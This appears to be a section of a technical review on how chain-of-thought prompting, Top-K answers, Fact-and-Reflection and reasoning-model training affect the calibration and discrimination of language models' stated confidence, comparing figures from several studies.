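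### Problems that need reasoning

Xiong and colleagues included such questions. The table compares a CoT prompt with a plain request for an answer and a confidence, again on GPT-3.5.

| Dataset | Accuracy, plain → CoT | ECE, plain → CoT | AUROC, plain → CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80.3% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 |
| Dates | 47% → 73.2% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 |
| StrategyQA | 65.8% → 67.9% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 |
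| Law | 45.5% → 51.7% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 |

ECE changed by almost the same amount as accuracy, in the opposite direction. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by 52 points with reasoning and ECE fell by 56. On business ethics, accuracy fell by 6 points and ECE rose by 7. We would expect this pattern if the model's confidence stayed the same. If the model was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence equals accuracy plus ECE. That sum is close to 90% or a little above on every dataset, and it differs by no more than 4 points between the two prompts.

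AUROC did not improve on average. It fell from 0.58 to 0.55, mostly because of GSM8K and the date problems. (Another table in the paper puts the plain AUROC on dates at 0.57, in which case reasoning made no difference there.)

GPT-4 shows the same pattern most clearly. With a CoT prompt, it answered 93.6% of the GSM8K problems correctly and stated 100% confidence every time. Its average confidence was therefore close to its accuracy, with an ECE of 0.064, but its AUROC must have been exactly 0.5 because identical confidence scores can't distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 had a worse ECE of 0.31 on the same problems but a better AUROC of 0.81.

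The older GPT-3 did much the same on five datasets. Its accuracy with CoT ranged from 45% to 68%, but accuracy and ECE always added up to between 97% and 100%, and AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.51, so it evidently stated confidence near 100% regardless of the question.

One possible reason is that a model's internal estimate of its accuracy is largely separate from the confidence it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the two correspond to almost perpendicular directions in a model's activations. A change that improves the answer may therefore leave the stated confidence unchanged.

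Asking for a confidence in each step gave somewhat better discrimination than ordinary CoT. For GPT-3.5, mean AUROC over the five datasets rose from 0.55 to 0.60, with most of the gain coming from date problems (0.57 to 0.72). Because the step confidences are multiplied together, longer solutions tend to get lower overall confidence, which may help if harder problems take more steps. Mean ECE was 0.24 with both prompts, and mean accuracy was about 3 points lower with step confidences. On GSM8K, ECE rose from 0.10 to 0.22, much more than the 4-point loss of accuracy can explain. Multiplying the confidences of many steps may have made the model underconfident there, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

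### One CoT response against one Top-K response

Xiong and colleagues also ran the Top-K prompt on GPT-3.5, with one response per question. The prompt follows the original design and does not include an instruction to reason first.

| Dataset | Accuracy, CoT / Top-K | ECE, CoT / Top-K | AUROC, CoT / Top-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.3% / 22.8% | 0.101 / 0.196 | 0.548 / 0.585 |
| Dates | 73.2% / 33.3% | 0.234 / 0.261 | 0.574 / 0.742 |
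| StrategyQA | 67.9% / 61.3% | 0.220 / 0.140 | 0.598 / 0.613 |
| Law | 51.7% / 42.2% | 0.397 / 0.167 | 0.522 / 0.589 |
| Business ethics | 61% / 67.0% | 0.300 / 0.124 | 0.560 / 0.733 |

Top-K did better than CoT on average, with an ECE of 0.18 versus 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.65 versus 0.56. But CoT had a lower ECE on GSM8K and a slightly lower one on the date problems.

On GSM8K, Top-K narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy by lowering confidence, while CoT narrowed it by raising accuracy. With Top-K, the model solved fewer than one problem in four, and its mean confidence can't have been above 42%, the sum of accuracy and ECE. With CoT, its mean confidence was probably near 90%. Someone who wants the answers to arithmetic problems would choose CoT, since a right answer is more useful to them than a wrong one given with low confidence.

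Top-K's lower confidence is a clear advantage on law and business ethics, where reasoning changes accuracy little. With Top-K, the sum of accuracy and ECE is 59% on law and 79% on business ethics, compared with about 91% on both with CoT.

Which prompt has the lower average ECE also depends on the model. For GPT-3, the order was reversed, with CoT averaging 0.42 and Top-K 0.52. With Top-K, GPT-3 got only 12% of the GSM8K problems and 16% of the date problems right but stayed highly confident, so its ECE was high. Top-K still had a slightly higher AUROC, at 0.54 against 0.50.

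Top-K ranking and chain-of-thought prompting can be combined, but the more recent Top-K studies have the model reason first in every condition, so they don't show how the reasoning itself affects stated confidence.

### Fact-and-Reflection

"Think step by step" doesn't specify how a model should reason. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Fact-and-Reflection (FaR) Improves Confidence Calibration of Large Language Models*, argue that a model may base its reasoning too heavily on the first fact it writes down, much as people anchor on an initial figure. Their prompt therefore has the model list the facts it needs, then name sources for them, then reason over the whole list before answering.

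The experiments used GPT-3 on 229 yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA and 100 factual questions from WebQuestions, and the results were averaged across the two sets. The main results measure confidence with the average token probability of the answer and P(True). They leave out stated confidence, which had the worst calibration of the three measures, with an average ECE of 0.427 across eight prompts.

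| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE, token probability | ECE, P(True) | Mean ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.3% | 0.255 | 0.351 | 0.303 |
| Generate knowledge first | 69.9% | 0.278 | 0.381 | 0.330 |
| CoT | 67.2% | 0.250 | 0.343 | 0.296 |
| Self-Ask, sub-questions answered together | 60.4% | 0.170 | 0.350 | 0.260 |
| Self-consistency | 63.3% | 0.359 | 0.335 | 0.347 |
| Tree-of-thought variant | 58.5% | 0.234 | 0.427 | 0.330 |
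| Fact-and-Reflection | 64.0% | 0.139 | 0.316 | 0.228 |

Most prompts that break the question into steps lowered ECE. Fact-and-Reflection lowered it by about a quarter, but was about 3 points less accurate than ordinary CoT. CoT barely changed ECE even though it raised accuracy by 7 points, so confidence must have risen too. Asking the model to generate some knowledge first gave the highest accuracy in the table, but also a higher ECE than the standard prompt.

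With so few questions, differences of one or two hundredths are not meaningful. Adding components to the prompt also did not steadily lower ECE. Listing facts alone gave an ECE of 0.264, adding sources raised it to 0.295, reflecting on facts without sources gave 0.284, and the full sequence gave 0.228. Either the parts work only in combination or some of these differences are noise. The full prompt also lowered ECE on StrategyQA for three open models with 13 billion parameters, from 0.194 to 0.111 for Vicuna and by smaller amounts for Baichuan 2 and Llama 2.

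Zhao and colleagues report a further measure, the macro-average calibration error. It averages the shortfall from 100% on right answers and the confidence on wrong ones:

$$\text{MacroCE} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1-\bar c_{\text{right}}) + \bar c_{\text{wrong}}\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[1-(\bar c_{\text{right}}-\bar c_{\text{wrong}})\bigr].$$

Despite its name, it depends only on how far apart the two means are, so it measures discrimination. Lowering every score by 10 points doesn't affect it. By this measure CoT made things worse, raising the error from 0.546 to 0.623, and so did every other established prompt they tried. Fact-and-Reflection lowered it to 0.470. (An average of two errors can't exceed 1, yet the paper gives 1.063 for stated confidence, so the values are probably sums. If so, GPT-3's stated confidence was on average slightly higher on wrong answers than on right ones.)

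Some of the improvement may come from answers that express doubt, such as "False, but there is not yet sufficient evidence to answer". These made up 8.8% of answers with Fact-and-Reflection and 3.9% with CoT. With Fact-and-Reflection, 25% of the doubtful answers were correct, compared with 67% of the others. This gap may overstate how useful expressed doubt is as a warning sign, because some of the doubtful replies declined to answer, and the grading required a match with the reference answer, so they could not be marked correct.

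Self-consistency and the tree-of-thought variant, in which the model simulates several experts discussing the question, both had a higher mean ECE than the standard prompt. This may not contradict the finding that several guesses improve calibration, because Zhao and colleagues used ten samples only to choose an answer by majority vote. They then measured confidence in that answer by other means, not by the share of samples that agreed. The model also didn't have to divide probability among the candidates, as a Top-K prompt encourages. Llama 3.1 70B likewise became more confident in its answers, as measured by P(True), when it merely saw other candidates.

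Whether ECE increases also depends on the confidence measure. Self-consistency raised ECE for token probability and lowered it slightly for P(True), while the tree-of-thought variant did the reverse.

### What reasoning does to token probabilities

After a model has written "so the total is 14", the next token of the answer is hardly in doubt. Its probability reflects how clearly the reasoning points to 14, and a wrong calculation can point to its result as clearly as a right one. If $r$ is a chain of reasoning for question $q$, the probability of answer $a$ over all chains is

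$$P(a\mid q) = \sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r).$$

A single response shows only $P(a\mid q,r)$, the probability of answer $a$ given the question $q$ and the one reasoning chain $r$ in that response. Suppose a model follows a chain that leads to A with 99% probability 60% of the time, and otherwise follows one that leads to B with 99% probability. Its overall probability of A is about 60%, but each chain gives its answer 99%. Sampling several responses can recover the uncertainty, because it comes from which chain the model follows.

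*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect on multiple-choice questions. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with AUROC computed from the token probabilities of the options.

| Dataset | Accuracy, direct → CoT | AUROC, direct → CoT |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 90.5% → 97.7% | 0.860 → 0.774 |
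| CommonsenseQA | 90.2% → 95.0% | 0.798 → 0.747 |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 80.8% → 91.6% | 0.800 → 0.761 |

Reasoning also concentrated the probability on fewer options. Entropy, a measure of how spread out the probability is, fell by half to almost three quarters. AUROC could have fallen partly because reasoning corrects the doubtful mistakes and leaves the confident ones, as described earlier, but that is unlikely to be the only cause. Cheng and colleagues also plotted the probabilities of wrong answers separately for a small reasoning model. Wrong answers had lower probabilities than answers in general when the model didn't reason, but about the same when it did.

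Xiong and colleagues' GPT-3 figures fit this. When they used the probability of the answer tokens as the measure of confidence, AUROC averaged 0.62 with Top-K and 0.55 with CoT, and CoT scored lower on four of the five datasets.

Cheng and colleagues then tried eight methods for detecting hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. They tested each method with three reasoning prompts, four models, four datasets and two ways of grading. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 comparisons (57%), when half would be expected if reasoning had no effect. EigenScore, which measures disagreement among several samples, got worse in 48 of its 96 comparisons. A method in which the model checks its answer against other samples got worse in 68 of 96.

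The evidence on stated confidence is less clear than the paper suggests. Cheng and colleagues list stated confidence among the methods that step-by-step reasoning harms most, and describe a wrong answer about Walter Matthau's first film whose stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0 when the model cited "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia". But their counts for the seven other methods add up to 398 of the 440 declines, which would leave 42 declines in 96 comparisons for stated confidence, slightly fewer than half.

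Confidence in a direct answer can help decide whether a question needs reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested this on three models whose reasoning can be switched on or off. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, reasoning raised accuracy over seven datasets from 54.1% to 79.9%. They looked for a confidence threshold above which a model could skip reasoning and stay within about a percentage point of its accuracy with reasoning. When they measured confidence as the difference in probability between the two most likely tokens, GPT-OSS-20B could skip reasoning on 32% of questions. When they used stated confidence, GPT-OSS-20B could skip it on fewer than 1% of questions, Qwen3-32B on about 1%, and Qwen3-8B on none.

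## Are models trained to reason at length better calibrated?

A reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before it answers, even when the prompt does not ask for one. Developers train such models in two main ways. In distillation, the model learns to imitate long reasoning written by a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, it is rewarded when its reasoning ends in a correct answer. The resulting text, called a trace, differs from what an ordinary chat model writes when told to "think step by step". In a trace, the reasoning model considers several answers, checks its work, reverses earlier conclusions and adds remarks such as "I'm not sure".

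Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, call this behaviour slow thinking and argue that it makes stated confidence more accurate. In one of their traces, a model has to name the Athenian reformer who set up the council of 500. It settles on Cleisthenes early and never changes its answer, but its confidence falls when it brings up Pericles and rises again when it rejects him.

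### Matched pairs of models

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with chat models from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. They gave every model the same prompt, with instructions to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten labels, from "Almost no chance" (0–10%) to "Almost certain" (90–100%). The chat models therefore also reasoned step by step, so the comparison is between two kinds of reasoning.

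The test used 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. TriviaQA and NonambigQA contain factual questions. The other four datasets are the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, two difficult multiple-choice tests.

The factual questions matter most because reasoning barely changes accuracy on them, so a lower ECE there must come at least partly from a change in stated confidence. On TriviaQA, the chat model Qwen2.5-Instruct got 71.8% of the questions right, with an ECE of 0.129. R1-Distill-Qwen, a reasoning model from the same family, got 72.7% right, with an ECE of 0.042. The chat model chose one of the top two confidence labels for more than 80% of its answers, while the reasoning model used a wider range of labels, though it rarely went below 55%.

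The two effects are harder to separate on the multiple-choice tests. R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE on SuperGPQA mathematics was 11.5 points lower than the chat model's, but its accuracy was 10.7 points higher, so average confidence may hardly have changed. On the non-mathematical part, ECE was 18.6 points lower and accuracy was only 6.8 points higher.

Yoon and colleagues report that reasoning models did better than their chat counterparts on every calibration metric in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and dataset. The three exceptions are in AUROC. Their appendix shows a fourth exception, in which R1-Distill-Qwen had a higher ECE than its chat counterpart on MMLU-Pro mathematics (0.105 against 0.094). The preprint also gives identical figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, on all six datasets. Two different models would not match to three decimals everywhere,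 so at least one set is probably a copying error. Without those two models, the reasoning models did better on every metric in 20 of 24 combinations.

### Labels or percentages

The kind of improvement depends on how the model states its confidence. Yoon and colleagues repeated the factual tests with a prompt that asked for a probability instead of a label. The table shows both versions, with the chat model first and the reasoning model second.

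| Family and dataset | Accuracy (labels) | ECE, labels | AUROC, labels | ECE, plain number | AUROC, plain number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.195 → 0.184 | 0.735 → 0.806 |
| Qwen2.5, NonambigQA | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 0.374 → 0.380 | 0.672 → 0.770 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.103 → 0.080 | 0.782 → 0.832 |
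| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 0.217 → 0.306 | 0.702 → 0.784 |
| EXAONE 3.5, TriviaQA | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.163 → 0.133 | 0.688 → 0.841 |
| EXAONE 3.5, NonambigQA | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 0.357 → 0.330 | 0.647 → 0.796 |

With labels, the reasoning models had a lower ECE in every row, and their mean was 0.145, compared with 0.198 for the other models. With plain numbers, the mean ECE was about 0.235 for both kinds of model. The reasoning models' average advantage in AUROC, however, was larger with plain numbers (0.10) than with labels (0.04). Reasoning models therefore seem to have better information about which answers are right, but they need the labels to lower their average confidence. Assuming R1-Distill-Qwen was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence on TriviaQA was about 77% with labels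 and 91% without.

The AUROC advantage with labels also depends on how the model chooses its tokens. In the main experiments, the model chose the most probable token at each step. When R1-Distill-Qwen instead sampled tokens at the recommended temperature of 0.6, its AUROC was 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below the chat model's 0.769 and 0.720. Its ECE remained much lower. Yoon and colleagues suggest that using more confidence levels lowers a model's AUROC. But giving tied answers different confidence levels at random leaves AUROC unchanged on average, so it falls only if the finer distinctions tend to rank wrong answers above correct ones.

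The cleanest comparison uses Qwen3, which can reason at length or not with the same weights. One version of the test used verbal labels without numbers, and Qwen3's figures there do not duplicate another model's. In that version, turning reasoning on lowered ECE on TriviaQA from 0.169 to 0.079, and raised AUROC from 0.673 to 0.778 and accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%. Differences in training between models can't explain this result, although Qwen3 did learn its two modes separately.

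### Stopping the reasoning early

Yoon and colleagues ran three experiments to find out whether slow thinking causes the improvement. In the first, they cut each trace at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, made the model answer at each point, and recorded its confidence. They used the two factual datasets because accuracy there changes little when reasoning stops early.

Calibration and discrimination improved steadily in reasoning models from all four families as they reasoned, except that Qwen3's ECE showed no clear trend. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE fell from 0.150 with no reasoning to 0.042 with the full trace, while its AUROC rose from 0.689 to 0.782 and its accuracy from 69.7% to 72.7%. The chat models mostly showed no trend, and their Brier scores on NonambigQA were best with no reasoning.

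A reasoning model has learned to answer after it finishes thinking, so interrupting it early may itself cause some of the poor calibration measured at that point. Still, the contrast with the chat models fits the results for ordinary CoT prompts, which raised accuracy but did little to improve discrimination. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) likewise concludes that self-reported confidence is trustworthy only after a model has explored the possible answers.

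More reasoning of the same kind does not always improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues found no reliable improvement when they added "Wait" at the end of finished traces to make the models continue.

### Removing the alternatives

In the second experiment, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning traces, then gave the rewritten traces back to that model and asked for an answer and a confidence label. One rewrite removed only hedges such as "I think" and "maybe". Another made the reasoning linear by removing explored alternatives and backtracking. A third removed only the explicit reasoning about confidence.

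| Trace given to the model | TriviaQA, ECE / AUROC | NonambigQA, ECE / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 / 0.782 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| No reasoning about confidence | 0.063 / 0.763 | 0.187 / 0.718 |
| No hedges | 0.109 / 0.837 | 0.262 / 0.784 |
| Linear | 0.161 / 0.734 | 0.341 / 0.728 |
| No reasoning at all | 0.150 / 0.689 | 0.359 / 0.618 |

Making the reasoning linear harmed calibration the most. On TriviaQA, it left the model no better calibrated than it was without reasoning. Yoon and colleagues conclude that exploring alternatives and revising earlier steps matter most for calibration.

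However, GPT-4.1 was also told to remove hedges in the linear rewrite, so the effect of removing alternatives is better measured against the trace without hedges than against the original. Relative to that trace, removing the alternatives raised ECE by 0.052 on TriviaQA and 0.079 on NonambigQA, while removing the hedges had already raised it by 0.067 on each dataset. The alternatives had a clearer effect on discrimination, as removing them lowered AUROC by 0.103 on TriviaQA and 0.056 on NonambigQA.

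The counter-evidence explanation of Top-K prompts predicts this fall in AUROC. A reasoning trace also gives the model a better chance to weigh rival answers than a Top-K list does, because the model writes out the evidence before stating any probability.

The experiment does not quite establish this, because the linear rewrite kept only the details that supported the final answer. One question was which country's highest order is the Order of the Elephant. The original trace considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway and ends "fairly confident, but I'm not 100% sure". The linear version is three short paragraphs in favour of Denmark. Reading such a one-sided case would probably make a model more confident even if exploring alternatives had never helped it. The rewrite is also much shorter than the original, and the experiment included no similarly short version that kept the alternatives.

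Without hedges, R1-Distill-Qwen almost always stated a confidence of 95% or 65% on TriviaQA, and its answers were generally right at 95% and wrong at 65%. Hedges lowered its confidence on both right and wrong answers, which brought its average confidence closer to its accuracy but made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart. A user who wanted to find errors would have done better with the hedges removed, and could have corrected the average confidence afterwards.

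Three of the six reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen, rarely reasoned about their confidence, so Yoon and colleagues inserted a sentence into the models' reasoning traces that made them do so. This extra step can't explain much of those models' advantage, because leaving it out changed R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE by about 0.02 or less.

### Worked examples and Top-K prompts

In the third experiment, Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces into each chat model's prompt as examples. They also tried a Top-K prompt with K = 4. The table compares both with the ordinary CoT prompt and with a reasoning model from the same family. Each cell gives ECE, then AUROC.

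| Chat model and dataset | Ordinary CoT | Top-K | Three slow examples | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, TriviaQA | 0.129 / 0.769 | 0.141 / 0.780 | 0.091 / 0.784 | 0.042 / 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5, NonambigQA | 0.297 / 0.720 | 0.327 / 0.698 | 0.269 / 0.696 | 0.195 / 0.749 |
| GLM-4, TriviaQA | 0.084 / 0.675 | 0.139 / 0.737 | 0.029 / 0.796 | 0.029 / 0.777 |
| GLM-4, NonambigQA | 0.246 / 0.643 | 0.319 / 0.695 | 0.126 / 0.715 | 0.209 / 0.721 |
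| EXAONE 3.5, TriviaQA | 0.130 / 0.749 | 0.160 / 0.771 | 0.096 / 0.798 | 0.104 / 0.763 |
| EXAONE 3.5, NonambigQA | 0.302 / 0.721 | 0.372 / 0.693 | 0.279 / 0.759 | 0.288 / 0.743 |

On average, the chat models with three examples did about as well as the reasoning models, with an ECE of 0.148 against 0.145 and an AUROC of 0.758 against 0.756. Accuracy on TriviaQA stayed about the same. For these models, a prompt therefore gave much of the benefit of reasoning training on factual questions, though it was longer and more specific than "think step by step".

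Yoon and colleagues report a larger improvement for GLM-4 on TriviaQA, from an ECE of 0.150 to 0.029. The 0.150 comes from a two-turn prompt, in which the model answers first and assesses its confidence in a second message. With the ordinary one-turn prompt, GLM-4 already had an ECE of 0.084. The choice of baseline also matters for Qwen2.5 on NonambigQA, where the examples raised AUROC over the two-turn prompt but lowered it below the one-turn prompt.

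In their published abstract, Yoon and colleagues credit this experiment with "fully isolating slow thinking" as the source of the gains. That claim is too strong, because none of the chat models received three examples of ordinary, linear reasoning for comparison. Some of the improvement may come from having worked examples of any kind.

Top-K did worse than ordinary CoT on calibration in all six rows, and also in both tests of Qwen3 without its thinking mode. The 2023 experiments found the opposite on harder factual questions. Part of the reason is that asking for four answers made some models less accurate. GLM-4's accuracy fell from 81.4% to 76.4% on TriviaQA and from 64.0% to 55.4% on NonambigQA. Confidence did not fall to match. If the models were overconfident throughout, their mean confidence on TriviaQA was as high with four answers as with one, or slightly higher, so listing alternatives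 did not make them spread their confidence across the answers. Top-K did better than ordinary CoT on discrimination in four of the six rows. For EXAONE on TriviaQA, its AUROC of 0.771 was slightly above the reasoning model's 0.763.

### Factual questions that small models cannot answer

In *Thinking Out Loud*, Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025) examined distillation and reinforcement learning separately. They compared a chat model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with the distilled R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and with Skywork-OR1, the distilled model after further reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models reasoned step by step and stated their confidence as a plain percentage. Each table cell lists the chat model, the distilled model and the reinforcement-learning model in that order.

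| Dataset | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 9.7% / 65.7% / 51.3% | 0.752 / 0.240 / 0.183 | 0.695 / 0.813 / 0.928 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 39.4% / 62.6% / 63.6% | 0.411 / 0.217 / 0.174 | 0.603 / 0.798 / 0.790 |
| SuperGPQA (many subjects) | 31.2% / 48.1% / 50.4% | 0.446 / 0.352 / 0.298 | 0.644 / 0.659 / 0.665 |
| LiveBench (logic puzzles) | 42.7% / 73.3% / 84.7% | 0.472 / 0.152 / 0.074 | 0.556 / 0.777 / 0.876 |
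| SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | 5.3% / 7.3% / 6.8% | 0.623 / 0.702 / 0.624 | 0.615 / 0.611 / 0.615 |
| FreshQA (current facts) | 35.2% / 36.3% / 36.2% | 0.438 / 0.483 / 0.442 | 0.732 / 0.769 / 0.789 |

On the first four datasets, the reasoning models were much better calibrated, but most of this improvement came from accuracy. On AIME, distillation raised accuracy by 56 points and lowered ECE by 51. AUROC also rose, by about 0.2 on GPQA-Diamond and LiveBench, which ordinary CoT prompts had failed to do for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. (AIME has only 60 problems, each attempted five times, and the chat model solved so few that its AUROC there is imprecise.)

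Zeng and colleagues also report that mistakes often became harder to identify after distillation. They base this on the area under the precision-recall curve for wrong answers, which fell from 0.959 to 0.753 on AIME. But that measure depends on how common mistakes are. Random scores would give about 0.90 when 90% of the answers are wrong and 0.34 when 34% are, so 0.753 is the larger improvement over chance.

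On the factual questions, distillation raised ECE and reinforcement learning brought it back to about the chat model's level. This seems to contradict Yoon and colleagues, who tested the same Qwen2.5 and R1-Distill-Qwen models on factual questions and found the distilled one better calibrated. The two studies conflict much less when confidence is given as a plain number in both. With plain numbers, Yoon and colleagues also found no ECE advantage for R1-Distill-Qwen on NonambigQA, although its AUROC was higher, as it is here on FreshQA. SimpleQA is also far harder than either of their factual sets.

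Reasoning training also made models decline to answer less often. On the two factual question sets, the 32-billion-parameter chat model left 2,492 questions unanswered, compared with 76 for the distilled model and 63 for the reinforcement-learning model. The reasoning models gained little from the extra attempts. The distilled model got 3.7% of them right, with an ECE of 0.717.

ECE counts only the questions a model attempts, so the chat model may have looked better calibrated because it skipped the ones it was least able to answer. Zeng and colleagues checked this by comparing the models on questions that all of them attempted. Accuracy was nearly the same for the chat model (17.4%) and the distilled model (17.5%), but the distilled model still had a higher ECE, at 0.640 compared with 0.591. The reinforcement-learning model was close to the chat model, at 0.600. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning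 Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning leads some models to decline more questions and others to attempt more and get many of them wrong.

A much larger model did not have this problem. DeepSeek-R1 had a lower ECE than the chat model DeepSeek-V3 on both SimpleQA (0.324 against 0.515) and FreshQA (0.299 against 0.356). Part of the gain on SimpleQA came from R1's accuracy, which was eight points higher than V3's. On FreshQA, their accuracies were within about a point of each other.

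However, DeepSeek-R1's advantage depended on when it stated its confidence. When Zeng and colleagues asked it to evaluate its answer in a second message, its ECE on SimpleQA rose from 0.324 to 0.551, while DeepSeek-V3's stayed near 0.50.

### Does expressed doubt point to mistakes?

If reasoning models become better calibrated by expressing doubt, their doubts should be more common in wrong answers than in right ones. Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, provide evidence on this from 15,282 traces, written by 15 models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on text and image questions. GPT-4o marked which of nine behaviours appeared in each trace. For each behaviour $b$, they computed the difference in accuracy between traces with and without it, which they call lift:

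$$\text{Lift}(b) = P(\text{correct}\mid b) - P(\text{correct}\mid \text{not } b).$$

Reasoning models corrected themselves, tested alternative hypotheses and acknowledged uncertainty much more often than chat models. Depending on the dataset, they corrected themselves in 21% to 55% of traces, compared with 3% to 15% for chat models. They tested alternative hypotheses in 22% to 52% of traces (4% to 18% for chat models) and acknowledged uncertainty in 25% to 85% (4% to 28% for chat models). On text questions, accuracy was 12.4 points higher in traces with self-correction, 1.0 point higher in traces with hypothesis testing and 13.9 points lower in traces that acknowledged uncertainty.

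Nyandwi and colleagues treat the negative figure as a sign that expressing doubt is not a mark of good reasoning. For calibration, though, a negative figure is desirable, because expressions of doubt are useful only if they accompany mistakes. It matters more whether they identify wrong answers or just hard questions. To test this, the researchers had a small Qwen3 model answer each of 250 mathematics problems eight times and compared traces for the same problem. When the trace expressed uncertainty, accuracy was 9.4 points lower in the chat version of the model but 0.6 points higher in the thinking version, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The thinking version's expressions of doubt apparently reflected the difficulty of the problem and did not indicate which attempts had failed.

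This helps explain why removing hedges improved R1-Distill-Qwen's AUROC. If a model hedges on hard questions whether or not it finds the answer, the hedges lower its average confidence on roughly the right questions but can't distinguish its correct answers to those questions from its incorrect ones. The evidence for this comes from one small model and one kind of problem.

The near-zero lift for hypothesis testing is consistent with the claim that exploring alternatives improves calibration. Lift measures whether a behaviour is associated with right answers, and a model can explore alternatives equally often in right and wrong traces but with different results. It should lower its confidence when it finds a strong rival answer and raise it when it finds none.

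One of the nine behaviours, confidence calibration, means that the certainty expressed in a trace fits the strength of its reasoning. It had one of the highest lifts, with 99.6% of text answers right when GPT-4o marked it as present and 20.0% otherwise. But GPT-4o saw the correct answer before judging the trace, and it may have labelled confident reasoning as well calibrated because the answer was right. These figures are therefore weak evidence that a user who doesn't know the answer could recognise good calibration from the trace.

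Nyandwi and colleagues repeated the annotation on seven frontier models from five providers, using all 198 GPQA-Diamond questions, and the behaviours ranked in the same order by lift. For this check, they annotated only the responses visible to users and did not measure how accurate the models' stated confidence was. Michael and colleagues did measure this for commercial models in their life expectancy comparison, but not in matched pairs.

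## When does more reasoning make a model more overconfident?

Several studies report that models become more overconfident when they reason for longer, which seems to contradict the gains that Yoon and colleagues found in reasoning models. Extra reasoning can raise both confidence and accuracy, and an overconfident model's gap between the two widens only if confidence rises more. A 5-point rise in confidence narrows the gap by 10 points if accuracy rises by 15, but widens it by 5 if accuracy doesn't change. The effect therefore depends largely on whether more reasoning can produce more correct answers, and on what a study counts as correct.

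### Confidence in a claim or in an answer

*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) varied the number of tokens that Gemini 2.5 Flash could use for reasoning, from 0 to 24,576. The model had to predict the confidence label (low, medium, high or very high) that experts had given each of 300 statements in reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The researchers scored the labels from 0 to 3 and called the model overconfident if its average score was higher than the experts'. A second test used 1,053 substances and exposures that the International Agency for Research on Cancer has classified by the strength of the evidence that they cause cancer.

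On the climate statements, the model was 6% overconfident with no reasoning and 21.3% overconfident with a reasoning budget of 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% by 320 tokens. The paper does not define these percentages, which could be relative to the average expert label or to the whole scale. Accuracy on the climate statements rose from 41.7% to a peak of 45.0% within the first 192 tokens, a gain of ten statements. It then fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens and returned to 41.7% with the largest budget. On the cancer classifications, accuracy fell from 66.9% with no reasoning to 62.4% with the smallest amount of reasoning.

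*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites this study as evidence that extended reasoning worsens confidence calibration, but the study measured how well the model predicted experts' confidence in claims, not its confidence in its own answers. If experts have medium confidence in a claim about sea ice and the model predicts "high", the model has overestimated the evidence for the claim, but it could still have low confidence that "high" is the right label. To test calibration in the usual sense, the researchers would have had to ask the model how likely its predicted label was to be right.

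The increases also come from one model and from the bottom of the range of reasoning budgets, since 384 tokens is less than 2% of the maximum. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* found that Gemini 2.5 Flash often could not finish its reasoning on factual questions when the budget was small. Reasoning that stopped too soon may therefore explain some of the increase that Lacombe and colleagues measured. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger reasoning model, overestimated the climate labels by 0.07 on the 3-point scale. Two models that are not reasoning models overestimated them by more, the older Gemini 1.5 Pro by 0.23 and GPT-4o by 0.28.

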